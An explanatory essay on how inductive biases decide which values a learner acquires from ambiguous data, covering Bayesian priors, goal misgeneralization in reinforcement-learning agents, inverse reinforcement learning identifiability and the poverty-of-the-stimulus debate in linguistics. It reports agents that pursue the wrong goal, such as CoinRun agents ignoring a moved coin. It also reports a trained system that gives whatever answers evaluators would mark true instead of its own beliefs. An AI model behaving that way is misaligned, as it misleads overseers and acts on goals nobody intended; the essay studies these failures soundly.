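# Which Inductive Biases Decide the Values a Model Learns from Ambiguous Data

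## What decides between values that fit the training data equally well?

More than one rule fits any finite set of examples that a machine-learning system learns from. These rules agree on the training examples but can disagree on everything else. Something besides the examples must therefore determine which rule the system learns, and researchers call this its inductive bias. Gordon and DesJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the examples.

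The same ambiguity arises when a system learns a value. A value here means a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes over others, including in new situations. It does not imply feeling or consciousness. If two values fit the training examples equally well, a perfect training record cannot show which one the system has learned. The difference appears later, in situations where the two values lead to different actions. Such situations arise because developers train AI systems on a limited range of cases and then release them into a much wider one.

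A learner with no bias could not generalise at all. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s make this precise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) recounts one of them, which shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. But real problems share a good deal of structure, and a learner does well when its bias suits that structure.

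### Hypotheses, priors and evidence

The usual way to write a bias down comes from Bayesian statistics. The cognitive scientist Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, sets out the parts. A hypothesis *h* is a candidate account of the data *d*. Its prior, *p(h)*, is the weight the learner gives it before seeing those data. Its likelihood, *p(d|h)*, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the weight the hypothesis deserves afterwards:

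$$p(h|d) = \frac{p(d|h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d|h')\,p(h')}$$

The sum in the denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. When we compare two hypotheses, this sum cancels, and the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

A prior can rule out a hypothesis completely by giving it zero weight, and no amount of evidence can then bring it back. More often, a prior favours some hypotheses without ruling out the others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this second kind a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with curve fitting. In the example, a model fits a polynomial with many terms, and higher powers are penalised more heavily than lower ones. If the data points lie on a straight line, many polynomials pass through all of them, but the model learns the straight line because it has the smallest penalty. The model can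 still fit a curve if later points don't lie on that line.

Wilson's penalty favours simple curves, and simplicity is the most commonly proposed general prior. One measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given function or rule. Goldblum and colleagues use a prior that halves with every extra bit, so a rule that takes ten more bits to state starts out about a thousand times less likely. Description length depends on the programming language used. A language with a short built-in word for "price" and none for "place of origin" makes preferences about price simpler to state than preferences about origin, and a different language could reverse the order.

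### Cheap or local

Suppose an assistant sees records of a shopper's purchases, and the product the shopper chose was always both the cheap one and the locally made one. "Prefers cheap" and "prefers local" both explain every purchase. The assistant starts out 90% confident in "prefers cheap" and 10% in "prefers local", so the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of "prefers cheap".

People sometimes make mistakes, so suppose both hypotheses give each of these purchases a probability of 0.95. After a thousand such purchases, each likelihood has shrunk to 0.95^1000, but their ratio is still 1, so the odds remain 9 to 1. The assistant's confidence stays the same however many of these purchases the file contains.

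Then the shopper chooses a more expensive local product over a cheap import. This is a disambiguating example, one on which the competing hypotheses give different answers. The purchase had a probability of 0.05 under "prefers cheap" and 0.95 under "prefers local". Multiplying by the priors gives 0.045 and 0.095, so confidence in "prefers cheap" falls from 90% to about 32%. A second such purchase lowers it to about 2%.

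A simplicity prior would produce the original 9-to-1 preference if "prefers cheap" had a description about 3.2 bits shorter than its rival's. Each of the two purchases that distinguish the hypotheses provides about 4.2 bits of evidence for the rival, so one is enough to outweigh the preference. A moderate bias is therefore easy to overturn with data that separate the hypotheses, but no amount of other data will overturn it.

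### Values attributed and values acquired

The assistant in this example works out what somebody else wants, so its answer is a value it *attributes* to the shopper. If someone trained the assistant on the same records and then gave it a budget, whatever tendency guided its purchases would be a value it had *acquired*. The two can differ, since an assistant might correctly predict that the shopper will pay extra for local honey and still choose the cheapest jar when it does the buying.

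Much of the early writing on AI safety concerned attribution. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, learning a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that captures what humans care about. Its author thinks this would solve only the specification problem, the problem of stating the right goal, and would not be enough for safety. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Soares considers both how a system could learn what to value from labelled data and how it could model its operators' preferences and act on them.

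Training data doesn't fully determine which values a model acquires, just as the available evidence doesn't fully determine which values to attribute to it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two sets of network weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can both perform well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which set training produces depends on inductive biases and chance. They count a model as having a goal if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, without requiring any inner "desire".

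*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some levels, so that the two goals no longer always earned the same reward. The more of these levels they included, the rarer the failure became.

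Another of Shah and colleagues' examples fits the Bayesian account less well. Their agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not. Even the short episodes had enough information to tell the goals apart, since apples brought reward and shields never did, but an agent that always put shields first still scored well enough in them. So a disambiguating example has to affect the learner's score as well as its evidence, at least when the learner is a network trained to raise that score.

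Sometimes no such example is available. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) compare a system that reports its own beliefs with one that gives whatever answer its human evaluators would mark as true. Both earn the same reward as long as the evaluators make no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback in training is perfect.

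The subject covers both questions. They require the same mathematics, and a wrong answer to either can make a system optimize for a preference that nobody holds.

### Where a bias can sit

The shopper example has an explicit prior, but a neural network's prior emerges implicitly from many choices at once. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the architecture, initial weights, optimisation algorithm, training procedure, early stopping, regularisation and choice of loss. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also includes the format of the network's input data. The architecture, starting weights, optimiser, data order and earlier training data matter most for learned values.

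A network's architecture is its fixed structure of layers, connections and activation functions. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small filter across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used such networks in what is in effect a laboratory version of cheap-or-local. They rewarded agents for reaching one object in a maze, for example a red cross, so that "go for red" and "go for crosses" fitted equally well. Then they put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents tended to favour shape over colour, in line with earlier work on convolutional networks. Their choices were also consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the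 more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, which is some justification for calling these tendencies values. All the agents were convolutional, so the experiment did not test whether a different architecture would have favoured colour.

Chance enters through the starting weights and the order of the data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which a model gets wrong if it only checks for shared words.

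*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two sources of chance, starting weights and data order, matter about equally. But Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, have evidence that a single run's result may depend on the combination of the two and not be attributable to either alone. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities, varying only the starting weights and the data order, and then fine-tuned each on a new task. Pretraining loss was nearly the same for all of them, but accuracy on the fine-tuning cases that differed from the training cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When Yang and Park took ten runs and recombined their starting weights with one another's data orders, a run's original score predicted neither how its weights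 would do with other orders nor how its order would do with other weights.

The optimiser is the procedure that uses a network's errors to adjust its weights. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks from the same starting point. An optimiser called Shampoo produced more compact internal representations than two common alternatives, and networks trained with it forgot less of the earlier tasks. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, the optimiser can determine which of several near-optimal functions a network learns, even when their test errors are statistically indistinguishable. Both papers show that the optimiser can break ties, but neither is about values, so how often it breaks ties between values remains an open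 question.

### Why "architecture or data?" is too coarse

Earlier training data are the odd item among the five, because they are data. Modern language models go through several stages of training, and what a model learned in one stage is where it starts the next. Bayes' rule has the same structure. If *d*₁ are the data of the first stage and *d*₂ those of the second, and the two are independent once the hypothesis is given, then

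$$p(h|d_1,d_2) \propto p(d_2|h)\,p(h|d_1)$$

Whether something counts as inductive bias depends on which stage of training we consider, because the posterior from the first stage serves as the prior for the second. The assistant's 9-to-1 odds might have come from its design, or it might have started with even odds and then trained on text about bargain hunting that was nine times as likely under "prefers cheap". In the second case, someone who looks only at the purchase records would call the odds a bias, while someone who knows the full training history would attribute them to evidence.

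Griffiths makes the same observation about people. He describes a prior as everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to the learner, including innate constraints and data from other domains, and says people can learn their priors from experience. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Earlier training can also affect values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got two different values from identical fine-tuning data by changing the documents a model was trained on beforehand.

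Earlier training acts on a network somewhat as a prior would, but the order of the training stages can also matter. An ideal Bayesian would reach the same posterior whichever stage came first, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. In Brown and Young's agents, values from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could change their final values considerably.

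Grammar learning is the best-studied comparison. To find out how a learner gets from ambiguous sentences to one particular rule, researchers have counted what children hear, built Bayesian learners and trained neural networks. The dispute began over whether children need innate grammatical knowledge and has since widened to what a bias can consist of. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that language models are not evidence against innate biases, but show that such biases can look very different from what many linguists had assumed.

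## Can behaviour alone reveal the values behind it?

The assistant in the shopper example revised its conclusion after two purchases, partly because it had only two hypotheses to compare and a known rate of mistaken purchases for each. Real behaviour is harder to interpret because many different wants could lead to the same action, and nobody knows exactly how people turn wants into actions.

Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and an algorithm searches for the policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy, or a record of actions, and searches for a reward function that explains it. Ng and Russell's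 *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three early methods and named "degeneracy" as the key issue for all of them, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for every step fits any behaviour, since it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the possible reward functions by looking for the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which is an inductive bias chosen by hand.

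### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a commuter can walk straight to the office or go through a park, and always goes through the park. Rewards that come one step later count for 90% as much, which is to say that the discount factor, γ, is 0.9. Here are two of the many reward functions that explain the choice:

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 5 |
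| Home to park | 0 | 9 |
| Park to office | 6 | −4 |
| Total through the park | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 9 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4 |

Both make the park the better route by the same margin, but they describe different people. The first commuter doesn't care about the park itself but likes arriving at work after a stroll. The second loves getting to the park and hates leaving it.

The second column comes from the first by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). We pick a number Φ(s), the potential, for each situation *s*, with zero for any situation that ends the episode. Each step from *s* to *s′* then gets a new reward:

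$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the table, the park has a potential of 10 and the other places have zero. The commuter gains 10 on entering the park and loses 10 on leaving it, so the route's total reward stays the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change can alter the best policy.

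Within one known environment, more reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a change called S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average. If a bus is late half the time, a reward of 3 either way has the same average as 10 for a punctual bus and −4 for a late one. The paper's broadest class, optimality-preserving transformations, allows any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation. An observer who only ever sees the commuter take the park route couldn't tell whether the direct walk is worth 5.3 to the commuter or minus a million.

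### What more data can settle

For perfectly optimal behaviour, Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer can't narrow the reward down any further than this broadest class. Mistakes let the observer narrow it further. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of fallible people, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so people make worse mistakes less often. With the model's noise parameter set to 1, the commuter would go through the park about 60% of the time, because that route is better by only 0.4. A gap of 2 would raise this to 88%. The observer can therefore work out the size of the gap from the error rate, which leaves only potential shaping and S′-redistribution undetermined.

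Something similar happens when people compare two stretches of behaviour and choose the better one, which is the kind of data developers use to train reward models. If a judge with Boltzmann noise compared every possible pair many times, the choices would reveal the reward for every possible step. A judge who never made a mistake would reveal less, because their choices would show which option is better but not by how much. The noisy judge has this advantage only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the data is unlimited.

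Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if a system only has to act well in the environment where the behaviour was observed, but it matters when something changes. Suppose the commuter is in a hurry, and γ falls to 0.5. Under the first reward the direct walk is now better, by 5 to 3, while under the second the park is still better, by 7 to 5. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for the three standard models of behaviour. In all but trivial environments, after any change in the discount factor, however small, some of the rewards that fit a given behaviour equally well are as far apart as their measure allows. So for any true reward, there is another that fits the same behaviour but is too different to guarantee good results after the change. The same holds for a change in what the actions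 lead to.

This may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because the proof allows the rival reward to be arbitrarily extreme. Adding 1,000 to the reward for a punctual bus and subtracting 1,000 for a late one leaves the average reward unchanged if the bus is late exactly half the time, but raises it by 20 if the bus is late 49% of the time. A learner that considers only moderate rewards might avoid such cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that negative results of this kind can fail when the range of rewards is restricted.

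An observer who sees the commuter on both a relaxed morning and a rushed one can tell the two rewards apart, so the rushed morning is a disambiguating example. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for one standard class of noisy agents, observing behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity.

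No inductive bias can guarantee that a learner infers the right values from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate consider a learner with any rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. If two people behave identically but want different things, the rule gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one of them. But the proof covers every reward that anyone could conceivably have, so a bias that suits what people usually want could still be right about nearly everyone.

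### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All of these results assume that the observer knows how rewards produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

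Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π, which proves the theorem. So behaviour places no limit on the reward until we assume something about the planner.

Take a man who pays for a gym membership every January and never goes. Most of us would say that he wants to be fit and overestimates his future willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit him equally well:

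- The man wants nothing. His reward is zero everywhere, and his planner simply returns what he does.
- The man is perfectly rational. His reward is 1 for whichever action he actually takes and 0 for all others, and his planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He wanted to pay and stay at home.
- The man is perfectly anti-rational. His reward is −1 for the action he takes and 0 for all others, and his planner always picks the lowest.

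The ordinary explanation can also be reversed. If −*p* is the planner that treats any reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then (−*p*, −*R*) produces exactly the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*), because the two minus signs cancel. On this account the man wants to be unfit but pursues the opposite, and he is as overconfident about January as he is in the ordinary explanation.

Further observation can't separate any of these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the man would do in every situation. But a helpful AI system would treat him very differently depending on which pair it accepted. It would leave his habits alone if it accepted the second pair, and try to ruin his health if it accepted the reversed explanation. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever policy such a system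 follows, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, written *K*. Their argument has two steps. A program that outputs any compatible pair can be turned into one that outputs the policy, by adding a short instruction to apply *p* to *R*. And a program that outputs the policy can be turned into one that outputs a degenerate pair, since "reward 1 for doing what π does" takes only a few more symbols. Putting the two together, for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*),

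$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c$$

where *c* is the cost of the two short additions. It doesn't grow with the complexity of the person. The degenerate pairs are therefore within *c* bits of the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is. Reversing the signs is also a short operation, so (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) have nearly the same length.

A pair within *c* bits of the shortest can still be much less probable than the shortest. If the intended pair were the shortest by 20 bits, a prior that halves with every extra bit would favour it over each degenerate pair by about a million to one. The inequality doesn't rule this out. To conclude that the prior favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair to be much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and argue for it informally.

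Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner and reward would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. The degenerate pairs specify almost none of this, because in the first two the man never makes a mistake and in the third he makes the same one at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people sometimes revise their own after hearing an argument. If so, we can't tell from the man's behaviour which of his actions were errors. They also point out that centuries of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple way to split behaviour into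 a planner and a reward.

One can accept the proofs and still doubt the conjecture. The intended pair is surely complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the conjecture depends on whether the pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. That program may work by computing what the person wants and then how they go about getting it. If so, every degenerate pair contains the intended pair within its description of π and is slightly longer. The construction would also apply to physics, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. One could describe the universe by a blank initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet simplicity still seems a good guide to physical laws.

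This reply shows that the conjecture is unproven, but it optimistically assumes that the shortest account of human behaviour would include something in the brain that corresponds to a reward. That account might instead describe only neurons and learning rules. The reply also doesn't address the reversed pair. A planner that searches for the lowest value takes no more code than one that searches for the highest, and flipping the signs in a list of likes and dislikes barely changes its length. Simplicity therefore gives almost no grounds for deciding whether the man wants to be fit or unfit, which makes this part of the result harder to avoid.

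### What could break the tie

In principle, a description language could make the intended planner-reward pair the simplest by encoding it as a single "0" and making every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as applying a planner or flipping a sign have short descriptions. That seems fair, because designing a language with the right answer built in requires already knowing the answer. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. They show that when running time counts as well as program length, the zero-reward pair is still among the simplest, and so are the other two if planners can read the code that computes the reward.

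The result assumes unlimited data, but it also holds when data is limited. An observer with only a partial record of behaviour has to guess the rest of the policy, and the same recipe turns any policy they guess into the three degenerate pairs.

A more promising idea is to look inside the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other here, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she had used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if its variables meant what their names suggested. Brains don't have named variables, and in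 an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect brain model might not help without another function to extract the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since we constantly judge what others want and often agree. Even a weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than chance would predict, rules out the anti-rational man and the reversed explanation, though not the man who wanted exactly what he did.

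Knowledge of psychology can rule out more, but it has to be accurate. Skalse and Abate prove that inference based on perfect optimality tolerates no error in the model of the person. With Boltzmann rationality, the observer can be wrong about the amount of noise and still rank policies correctly, but even a slight error about the discount factor removes any guarantee. According to a large body of behavioural research, standard models also use the wrong kind of discounting. These are again worst cases, and experiments are more encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate one caused smaller errors.

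None of this is evidence about how actual neural networks generalise. Armstrong and Mindermann's ideal learner weighs every planner and reward by description length, but whether real networks favour short descriptions is an empirical question. A network can also predict what people do without splitting their behaviour into a planner and a reward. A network trained on human writing has seen many passages in which people explain one another's actions by their wants and mistakes, so that earlier training might supply some of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone does not provide.

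The theorem also concerns a different kind of ambiguity from the one in CoinRun. Armstrong and Mindermann take the agent's whole policy as given, so their planner-reward pairs all produce the same behaviour in every possible situation. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to different behaviour as soon as the coin moved. When a network acquires a value from limited examples, the open question is which policy it will follow in new situations.

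## What is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and what did counts of children's input show?

Linguists have argued about a similar question since the 1960s. A child hears a finite number of sentences, and many different grammars fit them, yet children in the same community end up with much the same grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences are too sparse or ambiguous to explain this on their own, so children must be born with some knowledge of what grammars are like, which constrains what they learn. In 1980 he named this the argument from poverty of the stimulus, the stimulus being the language a child hears.

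### Which "is" moves?

Chomsky's best-known example is the English yes/no question, which speakers form from a statement by moving an auxiliary verb (a word such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child who hears many such questions could infer either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears. To use the hierarchical rule, the child has to recognise that a string such as "the man who is tall" is a single phrase, the subject.

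| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The man is tall | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? |
| The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who is tall happy? | Is the man who tall is happy? |

Simple questions fit both rules, however many a child hears, just as the shopper's purchases of things that were both cheap and local fit either preference. Only a question with an extra auxiliary before the main one is a disambiguating example.

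Chomsky thought the linear rule was easier to compute because it needs only the order of the words. If so, a learner that preferred simple rules would wrongly choose it. Chomsky believed that children never make this mistake, and concluded that they are born with a constraint against linear rules.

### The argument premise by premise

Other writers had defended Chomsky's conclusion in many ways. They pointed out, for example, that children learn quickly, that they hear plenty of slips of the tongue, and that nobody rewards them for getting grammar right. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, listed thirteen such observations and then set out what they considered the strongest version of the argument:

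1. Children learn their first language either by general methods, the ones they also use to learn other things from experience, or with the help of innate knowledge specific to language.
2. If they use only general methods, they can't learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence.
3. They do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. So they don't use only general methods.
5. So they have innate knowledge specific to language.

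The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Pullum and Scholz accept premise 1 for the sake of argument, and premise 2 is true by their definition of general methods. Most of the dispute has been about premise 3, which is a factual claim about what children hear and what they come to know.

Pullum and Scholz take premise 3 to mean that the evidence is too rare for an ordinary child to come across enough of it. The premise can't mean that there is no evidence at all because, as the linguist Geoffrey Sampson pointed out, anyone who uses English sentences to show that a rule holds has found evidence that a child could in principle use too. To support the premise, a linguist has to say exactly what children know, identify the sentences that could teach it, and argue that nobody could learn it by general methods without those sentences. The linguist must then show that children don't hear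 those sentences and that they learn the rule anyway. A child who had never heard the phrase "by and large", but knew that it was good English, would be a clear case.

Chomsky offered no counts for the question rule, only the assertion that "you can easily live your whole life without ever producing a relevant example". Pullum and Scholz observe that this creates a problem for his own argument, because if people hardly ever produced such questions, some adults might be using the linear rule without anyone noticing.

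### Thirty children and a doll

In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) tested which rule children use. They had thirty children, aged three years two months to five years eleven months, put questions to a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* character. An experimenter would say, for instance, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." This prompt gave the child all the necessary words without showing which "is" should move. Each child got six such prompts, after three simple ones to check that they could form questions at all.

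The children gave 168 answers, of which 67 were ungrammatical. The younger half got 62% wrong and the older half 20%. But no child made the error that the linear rule predicts, such as "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Of the errors, 39 had an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15, the child broke off and started again, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?"

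The extra-auxiliary errors usually don't show which "is" a child copied, because nearly all the test sentences had "is" in both the relative clause and the main clause. A child who copied the first "is" to the front and left the original in place would say the same words as a child who did this with the main-clause "is". Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment to examine these errors and still concluded that children never adopt the linear rule.

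Even if they are right about that, innate grammar might not be the explanation. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested to them that a clause such as "who is watching Mickey Mouse" usually contains information the listener already has, and that children might just avoid moving words out of such clauses. Crain and Nakayama acknowledge that their results don't rule this out. Even the youngest child had been hearing English for more than three years, so the experiment can show which rule the children used but not how they arrived at it.

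### What kinds of evidence are there?

Researchers classify a learner's evidence in two ways. Positive evidence indicates that a form is grammatical, and negative evidence indicates that it isn't. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, call evidence direct if it consists of examples of the very construction in question, and indirect if the learner has to infer something from related constructions or from patterns in what people say. For the question rule, the four combinations look like this:

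| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The child hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" | An adult tells the child that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is wrong |
| Indirect | The child hears "The man who is tall waved, and then he left", where "he" stands for the whole phrase | The child notices that nobody ever asks questions the linear way |

Children seem to get very little direct negative evidence. Crain and Nakayama report the general view that adults don't correct children's grammatical mistakes, and that children normally ignore any corrections they do get. Children start making mistakes like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" at about three, and some still make them at seven.

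No amount of direct positive evidence can by itself teach a child that the linear question is wrong. A child who hears "Is the man who is tall happy?" learns that the main-clause "is" can move. But as the linguist Robert Freidin pointed out, the child could still believe that any auxiliary can move, which would make the linear question correct too. To reject it, the child must either assume that each kind of question has only one form or be able to treat the absence of linear questions as evidence. Pullum and Scholz call Freidin's point interesting and then set it aside. Their dispute with Chomsky's defenders is about direct positive evidence, which has the advantage of being countable.

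### Counting the questions

Pullum and Scholz began with the *Wall Street Journal*, because they had a large searchable archive of it. The 15th question in the archive distinguished the two rules, and the 180th, "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", had the same structure as Chomsky's own examples. They also found cases in an Oscar Wilde play and an episode of the sitcom *Mork and Mindy*.

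CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with young children, is closer to what children hear than the *Wall Street Journal* is. In one recording session with a girl called Nina, who had just turned two, Pullum and Scholz found three examples, including "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?" The linear rule would have moved "was" instead of "is".

Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. An earlier study of American families had found that children in the poorest households hear about 10 million words by age three. At four words per utterance, that makes 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30%, or 750,000, are questions. They thought at least 1% of questions would distinguish the rules, which gives 7,500. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750, and they asked why that wouldn't be enough.

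Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that the session Pullum and Scholz had searched contained more of these questions than any of Nina's other 55. They counted all 56, and then the recordings of a boy called Adam:

| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Yes/no questions that distinguish the rules | 0 | 0 |
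| "Where", "what" and similar questions that do | 14 | 4 |
| Share of all questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Share of all sentences | 0.03% | 0.02% |

These rates are far below the 1% that Pullum and Scholz had assumed, and none of the 66,871 sentences was a question like "Is the man who is tall happy?" Pullum and Scholz had also suggested that sentences such as "If you don't need this, can I have it?" count against the linear rule, because the first auxiliary stays in place. Legate and Yang found only ten of these in Nina's recordings, and doubted that even those would help, because children can hear where one clause ends and the next begins.

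Yang and colleagues recently found that 0.22% of sentences distinguish the two rules in text they were assembling to train language models on the scale of a child's experience, about seven times the rate in Nina's recordings. But at most two fifths of that text came from CHILDES, and the rest included film subtitles, conversations between adults, stories and simplified encyclopedia articles. Legate and Yang's figure may therefore still be right for speech addressed to children. Children also overhear adults, watch television and listen to stories, so it isn't obvious which mixture to count.

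### Is that enough?

Legate and Yang saw that a low count doesn't settle the matter unless we also know how many examples a child needs. Nobody knew that number, so they looked at other rules that involve a choice between two options. For each rule, they compared how often children hear the sentences that decide the choice with the age at which children make it.

One rule Legate and Yang considered is that English sentences need a subject. Young children often leave the subject out until about age three. Legate and Yang took the decisive evidence for the rule to be sentences like "There is a problem", where "there" refers to nothing, since a language that let speakers drop the subject would have no use for such a word. They found 140 of these in a sample of 11,214 adult sentences.

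| Rule | Sentences counted as evidence | Share of adult sentences | Age when learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| French verbs come before negation and adverbs | Sentences with that order | 7% | 1 year 6 months |
| English sentences need a subject | Sentences with an empty "there" | 1.2% | About 3 years |
| German and Dutch main clauses put the verb second | Sentences in the order object, verb, subject | 1.2% | About 3 years |
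| English questions move the main-clause auxiliary | Questions that distinguish the two rules | 0.03% (Nina) | By 3 years 2 months |

The evidence for the question rule is about 40 times rarer than the evidence for two rules that children learn at about the same age. Even by the recount's figure of 0.22%, it is less than a fifth as common as the evidence for those two rules, which is 1.2%. Legate and Yang conclude that children can't be learning the question rule from this evidence, and must know in advance that rules depend on structure.

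The comparison is a good idea, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks children can learn the rule from these few questions alone. But it depends on some doubtful assumptions. The age for the question rule is that of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, in which the younger children got most of their answers wrong, though their errors didn't follow the linear rule. A more serious problem is deciding what to count. Almost every English sentence has a subject, so if all of them counted as evidence, children should learn the subject rule much earlier than three. Legate and Yang mention this mismatch and take it as a sign that innate knowledge affects what children learn from their input. It could also mean that the frequency of a type of sentence is a poor guide to how much children learn from it.

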